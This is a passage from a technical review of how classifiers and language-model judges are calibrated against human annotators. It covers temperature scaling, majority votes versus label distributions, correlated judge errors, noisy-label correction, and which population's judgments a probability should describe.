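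The annotators in both medical datasets, ISIC 2019 and DermaMNIST, were simulated. For ISIC 2019, Tao and colleagues built a table of how often dermatologists confuse one condition with another, matched it to published agreement rates, and drew nine labels per image from it. If the consensus was melanoma, for example, each simulated dermatologist chose melanoma with probability 0.73 and an ordinary mole with probability 0.14. Every melanoma image therefore has the same underlying label distribution, however easy or hard it is to recognize. These experiments show that the methods can recover a known amount of disagreement, but they provide little evidence about how real dermatologists would label particular images.

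### A real model with a temperature below 1

The three clusters have a counterpart in visual question answering, where a model answers a question about a picture. In *Mind the Uncertainty in Human Disagreement*, Lan, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) tested two models, the older LXMERT and the stronger BEiT3, on a dataset in which ten people answered each question and said whether they were confident in their answer.

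The usual accuracy measure for this task is even more lenient than a majority vote, because an answer counts as fully correct if three of the ten people gave it. BEiT3 scored 0.842 and was underconfident by this standard. A temperature of 0.6 gave the lowest ECE, reducing it from 0.094 to 0.039, but it raised the average total variation distance between the model's probabilities and the human answers from 0.436 to 0.488. A temperature of 2.0 lowered that distance to 0.340. For LXMERT, the best temperature for calibrating to accuracy was 1.05, which changed almost nothing.

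The effect is in the direction the theory predicts, but the distances are hard to interpret because Lan and colleagues weight each distinct answer by the average confidence of the people who gave it, regardless of how many people gave it. If nine people answer "green" and one answers "blue", all with equal confidence, the human distribution is 50–50. This weighting makes the human answers look more evenly spread than they were, which favors a high temperature.

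### Nine more comparisons

In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Wisdom Dogah compared two ways of fitting a temperature in nine configurations: three sizes of ResNet on CIFAR-10H, and three language models on each of the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI. Dogah fitted one temperature on a separate validation set with single labels and the other on half of the items that had label distributions, then tested both on the remaining half. Each configuration had three training runs.

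The temperature fitted to label distributions was higher in all nine, by a factor of about 1.3 for images and between 2.2 and 3.5 for language. It also always gave a smaller squared distance from the annotators, by an average of 0.003 for images and 0.079 for language. Replacing temperature scaling with isotonic regression gave similar results.

Part of the difference in language probably has nothing to do with voting. Models make many more mistakes on the disputed items in ChaosNLI than on ordinary ones, so a temperature fitted to ordinary items would be too low for ChaosNLI even if every label were a majority vote. Dogah also fitted one temperature with log loss and the other with squared distance. Tao and colleagues isolated the effect of the labels better, because they fitted both temperatures to the same items.

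The language results show how a change that brings a model closer to the annotators can either worsen or improve its ordinary ECE:

| Model and items | Accuracy against votes | ECE against votes, $T$ from single labels | ECE against votes, $T$ from label distributions | Improvement in squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SNLI | 0.748 | 0.091 | 0.130 | 0.045 |
| BERT-base, SNLI | 0.712 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.050 |
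| BERT-large, SNLI | 0.534 | 0.155 | 0.060 | 0.053 |
| DistilBERT, MNLI | 0.501 | 0.241 | 0.041 | 0.134 |
| BERT-base, MNLI | 0.531 | 0.204 | 0.054 | 0.119 |
| BERT-large, MNLI | 0.523 | 0.149 | 0.054 | 0.074 |

The ECEs have no sign, but if all the gaps in a diagram point the same way, we can work out the average confidence. On the SNLI items, DistilBERT's average confidence fell from about 0.84 to about 0.62, while its accuracy was 0.75. The model therefore went from being overconfident about the votes by about 0.09 to being underconfident by about 0.13. On the MNLI items, its average confidence fell from about 0.74 to near its accuracy of 0.50.

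DistilBERT usually picked the majority label on the SNLI items, so its accuracy against votes was probably well above its soft accuracy, and no single level of confidence could match both. On the MNLI items it picked the majority label only half the time, so its two accuracies must have been closer together, and lower confidence matched both better. The results for the three models on the SNLI items fit this explanation, because ECE against votes improved more for the less accurate models.

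Tao and colleagues suggest that anyone who also needs calibration against votes could fit to label distributions first and then apply ordinary temperature scaling. If both steps use temperature scaling, the second undoes the first. Dividing the logits by two temperatures is the same as dividing them by the product, and the product that best fits the votes is the temperature fitted to votes alone.

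Dogah also concludes that the problem grows with model size, but the experiments don't settle this. The order is reversed on the MNLI items, which the paper sets aside because accuracy there was only 50% to 53%. It calls this near chance, although guessing among three classes would give 33%. BERT-large was just as inaccurate on the SNLI items, yet the paper counts those as support for its conclusion. The increase on the SNLI items, from 0.050 for BERT-base to 0.053 for BERT-large, is also smaller than the variation between training runs.

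### Does ordinary calibration recover human disagreement?

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2022) are more optimistic about majority labels. In *Capture Human Disagreement Distributions by Calibrated Networks for Natural Language Inference*, they argue that a well-calibrated model already captures human disagreement, so there is little need to pay for many annotations per item. A calibrated model's confidence matches its chance of being correct. Because people decide what is correct, Wang and colleagues expect that confidence to reflect the spread of human opinion.

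The last step doesn't follow. A model can be right 75% of the time because it makes mistakes on items about which people fully agree. Still, the claim could be roughly true in practice, and they tested it with BERT-base. The ECEs below use majority labels, and the Jensen–Shannon distance (the square root of the divergence) measures how far the model is from the annotators' votes:

| Items | Change in $T$ | ECE | Jensen–Shannon distance |
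|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI, 5 votes each | 1 to 1.2 | 0.019 to 0.004 | 0.165 to 0.174 |
| Ordinary MNLI, 5 votes each | 1 to 1.5 | 0.055 to 0.014 | 0.190 to 0.220 |
| ChaosNLI, SNLI part | 1 to 2.0 | 0.134 to 0.024 | 0.244 to 0.200 |
| ChaosNLI, MNLI part | 1 to 4.0 | 0.297 to 0.030 | 0.343 to 0.233 |

On ChaosNLI, better calibration brought the model closer to people. Further training on vote shares gave a distance of 0.192 on the SNLI part, and a temperature of 2.0 did almost as well. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the temperatures of 2.0 and 4.0 on the test items. With a temperature of 1.2, which suited ordinary SNLI items, the distance fell only to 0.227.

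On the ordinary items, better calibration moved the model's predictions farther from the votes. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of votes. That is plausible, because the Jensen–Shannon measure favors overconfident predictions when there are few votes, but the claim still has no support on ordinary data.

Baan and colleagues repeated the test with RoBERTa on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. They too chose the temperature on the test items, to see the best that temperature scaling could do. A temperature of 2.0 cut the ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average total variation distance between the model's predictions and the annotators' votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Fewer items had very large errors, but fewer had almost no error too. The mean entropy error moved from −0.26 to +0.12, which means that the predictions went from less spread out than the votes, on average, to more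 spread out.

A small example shows how the ECE can improve so much more than the distance. Take two items with two classes. Everyone agrees on the first, and people split 60–40 on the second. A model picks the more popular class both times, with a confidence of 0.98:

| $T$ | Confidence on both items | Gap against soft accuracy (0.80) | Distance on clear item | Distance on disputed item | Average distance |
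|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | −0.18 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.875 | −0.075 | 0.125 | 0.275 | 0.20 |
| 2.81 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The last row is perfectly calibrated against individual annotators, but its average distance is the same as before. Temperature scaling has moved error from the disputed item to the clear one. The squared distance falls by nearly half because squaring gives more weight to one large error than to two moderate ones.

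Wang and colleagues are right that lowering an overconfident model's confidence often brings it closer to people's judgments, but a low ECE isn't evidence that the model can identify which items people dispute. The same limit applies when $T$ is fitted to label distributions instead of votes. For RoBERTa-Large in the experiments of Tao and colleagues, this change cut the ECE against sampled labels by more than two thirds but lowered the log loss only from 0.886 to 0.862. Part of that loss comes from disagreement that no model can remove, but the more flexible Dirichlet method reduced it to 0.839.

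*On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) proves that the remaining error can be severe. The proof covers models that fit their training labels with high confidence and whose scores change little near each training item. In the simplest case, the classes overlap in pairs, and an item in an overlap is equally likely to belong to either class. Each training item has only one label, so the model is confident in one class near some items and in the other class near their neighbors.

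Chidambaram and Ge set $T$ to the value that best fits the true label distributions. Raising $T$ can flatten a confident wrong prediction toward equal probabilities for all $K$ classes, but it can't produce one half for each of the two plausible classes. When the overlap is substantial, the average KL divergence from the true distributions grows like $\log K$, which is no better than guessing. The theorem is about large numbers of classes, so we can't use it to estimate how much is lost with the three classes of ChaosNLI. They also show that training on blends of neighboring items and their labels can avoid the problem, because it changes the model's predictions between training items.

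## When the majority vote is the right target, and when it is not

The best temperature for a model depends on the labels used to fit it, and the right labels depend on what the probability is supposed to mean. Suppose a model assigns "melanoma" a probability of 0.7 for a photograph of a mole. That could be the probability that a randomly chosen dermatologist would say melanoma, that a panel of dermatologists would choose melanoma by vote, or that the mole is a melanoma, which a biopsy can settle.

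The correct probabilities for these claims can be far apart. Imagine a large set of similar photographs. On each one, 70% of dermatologists would say melanoma, but biopsies confirm only 40% of the cases:

| Claim | Vertical axis of the diagram | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| A random dermatologist would say melanoma | Average share of dermatologists who say melanoma | 0.70 |
| Most of a panel of five would say melanoma | Share of photographs on which at least three of five say melanoma | 0.84 |
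| The mole is a melanoma | Share of moles that a biopsy confirms | 0.40 |

A model that assigns a probability of 0.70 to every case is calibrated for individual opinions, underconfident by 0.14 about the panel's majority vote, and overconfident by 0.30 about the disease. Collecting more opinions would not reveal the error about the disease.

### Predicting a panel's verdict

The majority vote is the right target when a vote decides the outcome. Chatbot developers often ask several people to compare two answers and treat the one most of them prefer as better. To save money, many now replace the panel with a language model, called a judge. The judge's confidence should be the probability that most of the panel would pick the same answer.

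In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) tested judges against human majorities on two collections of comparisons, AlpacaEval (chatbot answers) and TL;DR (summaries). Their strongest judge, GPT-4-turbo, was overconfident on both. It matched the majority on 72% of AlpacaEval comparisons, with an ECE of 0.217, and on 76% of TL;DR comparisons, with an ECE of 0.196. If its confidence exceeded its accuracy in every bin on AlpacaEval, its average confidence was about 0.94. These models are now old, but *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) cites 2025 work by Tian and colleagues that also found language-model judges overconfident.

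To improve calibration, Jung and colleagues show the judge five choices made by one annotator before asking it to judge a new comparison. They repeat this for five annotators and average the probabilities. GPT-4-turbo's ECE fell to 0.095 on AlpacaEval and 0.039 on TL;DR. Examples with random labels also lowered the ECE, to 0.113 and 0.079, so most of this improvement had little to do with imitating people. A judge that imitated people perfectly would be underconfident about the majority's choice, for the same reason as the oracle classifier.

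A user who needs 90% agreement with the majority can't simply accept every judgement with confidence of at least 0.9. On TL;DR, GPT-4-turbo reached the target this way in only 42% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Jung and colleagues instead choose the cut-off using 500 comparisons with known majorities. They start with a very high cut-off and lower it while an upper confidence limit on the error rate stays below 10%. They also use cheap judges first and pass a comparison to a stronger one only when confidence is too low. This method reached the target in 90.8% of the splits but left 44% of the comparisons without a verdict.

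### Inferring a hidden fact from votes

If a question has a correct answer that annotators can get wrong, their votes are evidence about that answer. Suppose there are two answers, equally likely in advance, and five annotators who are each right 70% of the time, independently of one another. If $k$ of them choose an answer, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is correct:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid k \text{ of } 5) = \frac{0.7^k \times 0.3^{5-k}}{0.7^k \times 0.3^{5-k} + 0.3^k \times 0.7^{5-k}}$$

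| Vote | How often it occurs | Winner's share of the vote | Probability that the winner is correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3–2 | 44% | 0.6 | 0.70 | +0.10 |
| 4–1 | 39% | 0.8 | 0.93 | +0.13 |
| 5–0 | 17% | 1.0 | 0.99 | −0.01 |

The strength of the evidence depends only on the size of the lead. A 3–2 vote gives the same evidence as a single annotator, because two votes on each side cancel. A 4–1 vote gives as much evidence as three annotators who all agree. Vote shares used as confidences would be underconfident except when the vote was unanimous, with an ECE of about 0.096.

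If the five people had been asked whether a message is polite, there might be no hidden fact. A 3–2 vote would then be a rough estimate that 60% of people find it polite, and the calculation that gives 0.70 wouldn't apply.

The calculation also changes when one answer is rare. If "yes" is correct for only 10% of items, a 3–2 vote for "yes" leaves it with a 21% probability, so "no" is the better label. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) consider two answers and annotators who all have the same error rate $e$ below one half. They prove that the majority vote is then the best possible guess on every item if and only if each answer is correct for a share of items between $e$ and $1-e$. For annotators who are right 70% of the time, that means between 30% and 70%. The theorem only covers which label to choose, and even when the majority label is the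 best choice, the vote share can be a poor estimate of the chance that it is correct.

The figure of 0.99 for a unanimous vote depends heavily on independence. If four annotators copied the fifth, every vote would be 5–0 and the answer would still be right only 70% of the time. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often language-model judges make the same mistakes. For $n$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, they calculate an effective number of judges:

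$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar\rho}$$

Ten small judges had an average correlation of 0.21 and an effective number of 3.5, meaning they provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on the same kind of task. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so their effective number was only 1.4. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Hossain and colleagues caution that the effective number doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

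Singer, Arab and colleagues (2026), in *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators*, checked vote shares and more elaborate methods on 39 datasets with human annotators and reference labels. The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, estimates each annotator's error rates together with the correct answers. GLAD also estimates how difficult each item is, and CrowdFM is a neural network trained on synthetic votes. The last column covers the six datasets with at least 1,000 items and an average of at least ten annotations per item:

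| Method | Usual direction of error | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling | ECE on six large datasets, before scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote shares | Underconfident | 0.120 | 0.106 | 0.123 |
| Dawid–Skene | Overconfident | 0.136 | 0.059 | 0.054 |
| GLAD | Overconfident | 0.137 | 0.061 | 0.049 |
| CrowdFM | Overconfident | 0.125 | 0.043 | 0.051 |

Vote shares are underconfident, as expected from the five-annotator example, and adding more annotators doesn't fix this. If a very large number of annotators are each right 70% of the time, the winning label's share approaches 0.70, but that label is almost always correct. Singer and colleagues prove more generally that, as the number of annotators grows, the vote share becomes calibrated only if the annotators are, on average, almost always right.

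They also prove that the exact Bayesian calculation is calibrated when its assumptions hold. The other three methods were overconfident in practice, perhaps because they had to estimate error rates from few votes, or because annotators shared mistakes that the methods counted as separate evidence. The lower ECEs on the six large datasets suggest that scarce data is part of the cause, though those datasets may also differ in other ways.

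Shared mistakes may also explain a result on 800 yes-or-no inference questions. Vote shares from ten people per question had an ECE of 0.169, while vote shares from eleven language models had an ECE of about 0.02. If the models tend to fail on the same questions, their majority is right less often than a majority of independent voters would be, so the vote share is less far below the majority's accuracy.

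Some of the 39 datasets are about sentiment or toxicity, where the reference label may be just another opinion. The ECE on those datasets doesn't clearly measure calibration to a fact.

### When the labels contain mistakes

A majority vote can make a good model look underconfident, but mistakes in the labels have the opposite effect. Suppose a model is 95% sure of its answers to yes-or-no questions, and it is in fact right 95% of the time. The labels, however, are wrong on a random 10% of the questions. The model's answer matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability

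$$0.95 \times 0.90 + 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.86$$

The point in the diagram is at (0.95, 0.86), so the model looks overconfident by 0.09. At confidence $p$, the expected height is $0.1 + 0.8p$. This line meets the diagonal at 0.5 and falls further below it as confidence rises, much like the curve of a truly overconfident model.

A majority vote can help here. If five annotators each make independent mistakes on 10% of the questions, their majority is wrong on less than 1%, and the false gap shrinks from −0.09 to about −0.008. If they each make mistakes on 30% instead, their majority is still wrong on 16%, and the false gap is −0.15. The majority label is therefore a good substitute for the truth when annotators are accurate and don't make the same mistakes.

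Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, correct the labels with arithmetic instead. Let $a$ be the probability that an annotator says yes when the truth is no, and $b$ the probability that the annotator says yes when the truth is yes. If the truth is yes for a share $m$ of the items with a given model score, the annotator says yes on a share

$$a + (b-a)\,m$$

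of them. Solving for $m$ shows how to correct each label $A$, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no: replace it with $(A-a)/(b-a)$. In the example, $a$ is 0.1 and $b$ is 0.9, so each yes becomes 1.125 and each no becomes −0.125. Neither value makes sense as a label, but where the model says yes with 95% confidence, their average is right:

$$0.86 \times 1.125 - 0.14 \times 0.125 = 0.95$$

This correction puts the point back on the diagonal, but it also increases the noise because it multiplies the difference between the two labels by $1/(b-a)$. That factor is 1.25 here, but 2.5 for annotators who are right 70% of the time.

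The correction assumes that annotators' error rates depend only on the true answer, not on the model's score. This fails if, for example, blurry images confuse both the people and the model. If $a$ and $b$ are unknown, one can estimate them from how often annotators agree, but only if their mistakes are independent given the true answer and the score. Three informative annotators are enough, or two if one can split the items by score into groups with different shares of true yeses. One must also assume that a particular annotator says yes more often when the truth is yes, because otherwise swapping all the true answers would fit the votes equally well. The method so far handles only two classes.

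Hanada and Futami tried it on CIFAR-10N, a set of images that each have three labels from real annotators, where the first two assumptions may not hold. They reduced the task to telling animals from vehicles. Recalibrating an image model to the average of the human labels cut its ECE against those labels from 0.028 to 0.0045, but worsened its calibration against the dataset's original labels. When they corrected the human labels first, calibration against the original labels improved, but the ECE against the human labels rose to 0.043.

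### Mistakes or legitimate differences

A point at (0.95, 0.86) can therefore mean two things, and the diagram doesn't show which. If the labels that contradict the model are mistakes, its 95% confidence may be justified. If they are reasonable opinions, that confidence overstates how many people agree with the prediction.

Researchers disagree about whether the majority vote is the right target. Purificato and colleagues treat each vote as an imperfect measurement of a true label. This is still the usual practice. *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation* (2026) cites a large survey of language datasets in which majority voting was the most common way to settle disagreements. Plank objects that voting hides real ambiguity, and prefers the word "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that only one view can be right. Singh and colleagues go further and argue that when annotators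 legitimately disagree, the label distribution is itself the correct target, not a noisy estimate of one. Someone who thinks the minority misread the question could accept this argument and still use the majority label, because the argument applies only to legitimate disagreement.

The choice can depend on the type of task. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which is about political texts, recommends a single label, with more weight given to more accurate annotators, when the answer can be verified, such as whether a bill passed. It recommends keeping the full distribution of labels when judgements differ systematically by party, race or gender. This is a reasonable start, but a single task can contain both mistakes and real differences of opinion.

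Asking the same person twice can help to separate errors from legitimate disagreement. In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) distinguish errors due to difficult items, lasting differences between annotators, and momentary lapses. Someone who marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" as true one day and false the next has had a momentary lapse. But a consistent answer can also be an error. In another of their examples, an annotator without medical knowledge twice rejects a true statement about vitamin D deficiency and bone fractures. Checking a medical reference can expose this kind of error when repeating the question can't.

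Natural language inference has no such outside check. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, therefore asked annotators to review their own reasons:

1. Four annotators labeled 500 of the MNLI items in ChaosNLI. They could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each choice, 1,933 in all.
2. At least a month later, the same four people saw all the explanations without names, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.
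3. A label counted as an error if the people who had chosen it rejected all of their own explanations for it.

The annotators rejected or were unsure about 11% of their own explanations. Of the 878 different labels the items received, 129 were errors by this definition. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But much of the variation remained, with items still averaging 1.50 labels each.

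Weber-Genzel and colleagues also tried a stricter test, which kept an explanation only if at least two of the other three annotators accepted it. Agreement rose to 0.69 and the average fell to 1.28 labels per item. This test probably removes more errors, but it can also remove a reasonable minority view, which is the usual objection to majority voting. The self-review may also have removed defensible answers, because reading other explanations could have persuaded people to change their minds.

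These results partly support both sides, since vote shares on such items exaggerate the range of reasonable answers and a majority label leaves some reasonable answers out. The 100 votes per item in ChaosNLI probably include similar mistakes, so a model that matched them exactly would reproduce some of those mistakes along with the real disagreements.

Where no single answer is clearly right, a system can also decline to give one. *Crowd-Calibrator* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) trains one model on majority labels and a second to estimate how a crowd would split. The system answers only when the first model's predicted distribution is close to the estimated crowd split. The two can also be close when both are near 50–50 and there is no clear answer, so some versions also withhold predictions that are spread over several labels. The method was better than existing methods at choosing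 which items to answer in natural language inference, and about as good in hate speech detection.

### Which people to ask

A label distribution describes a particular population. If 80% of doctors but 40% of patients would call a leaflet easy to understand, no single probability can be calibrated for both groups.

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) reports a large difference of this kind in SummEval, a set of 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers rated from 1 to 5 on four qualities. A language-model judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Larger judges agreed more with the experts, but hardly any more with the crowdworkers.

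One crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of about 0.62 with the average of the other four, so the crowdworkers were responding to something in common, and the data don't support carelessness as an explanation. The experts' ratings predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge's ratings did. The crowd's ratings depended mostly on which article was being summarized, and the experts' ratings also depended on which of 16 systems had written the summary.

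Narayanan couldn't determine why the panels differed. The experts rated the summaries in two rounds and could see one another's scores in the second, while the crowdworkers rated them once and anonymously, so the procedure may explain the difference as much as the choice of raters does. The study compares ratings, not probabilities, so it doesn't measure calibration. But both panels passed tests of internal consistency, which shows that such tests can't establish whether a panel is the right one. Adding more crowdworkers would have made the crowd's average more stable without bringing it closer to the experts' average.
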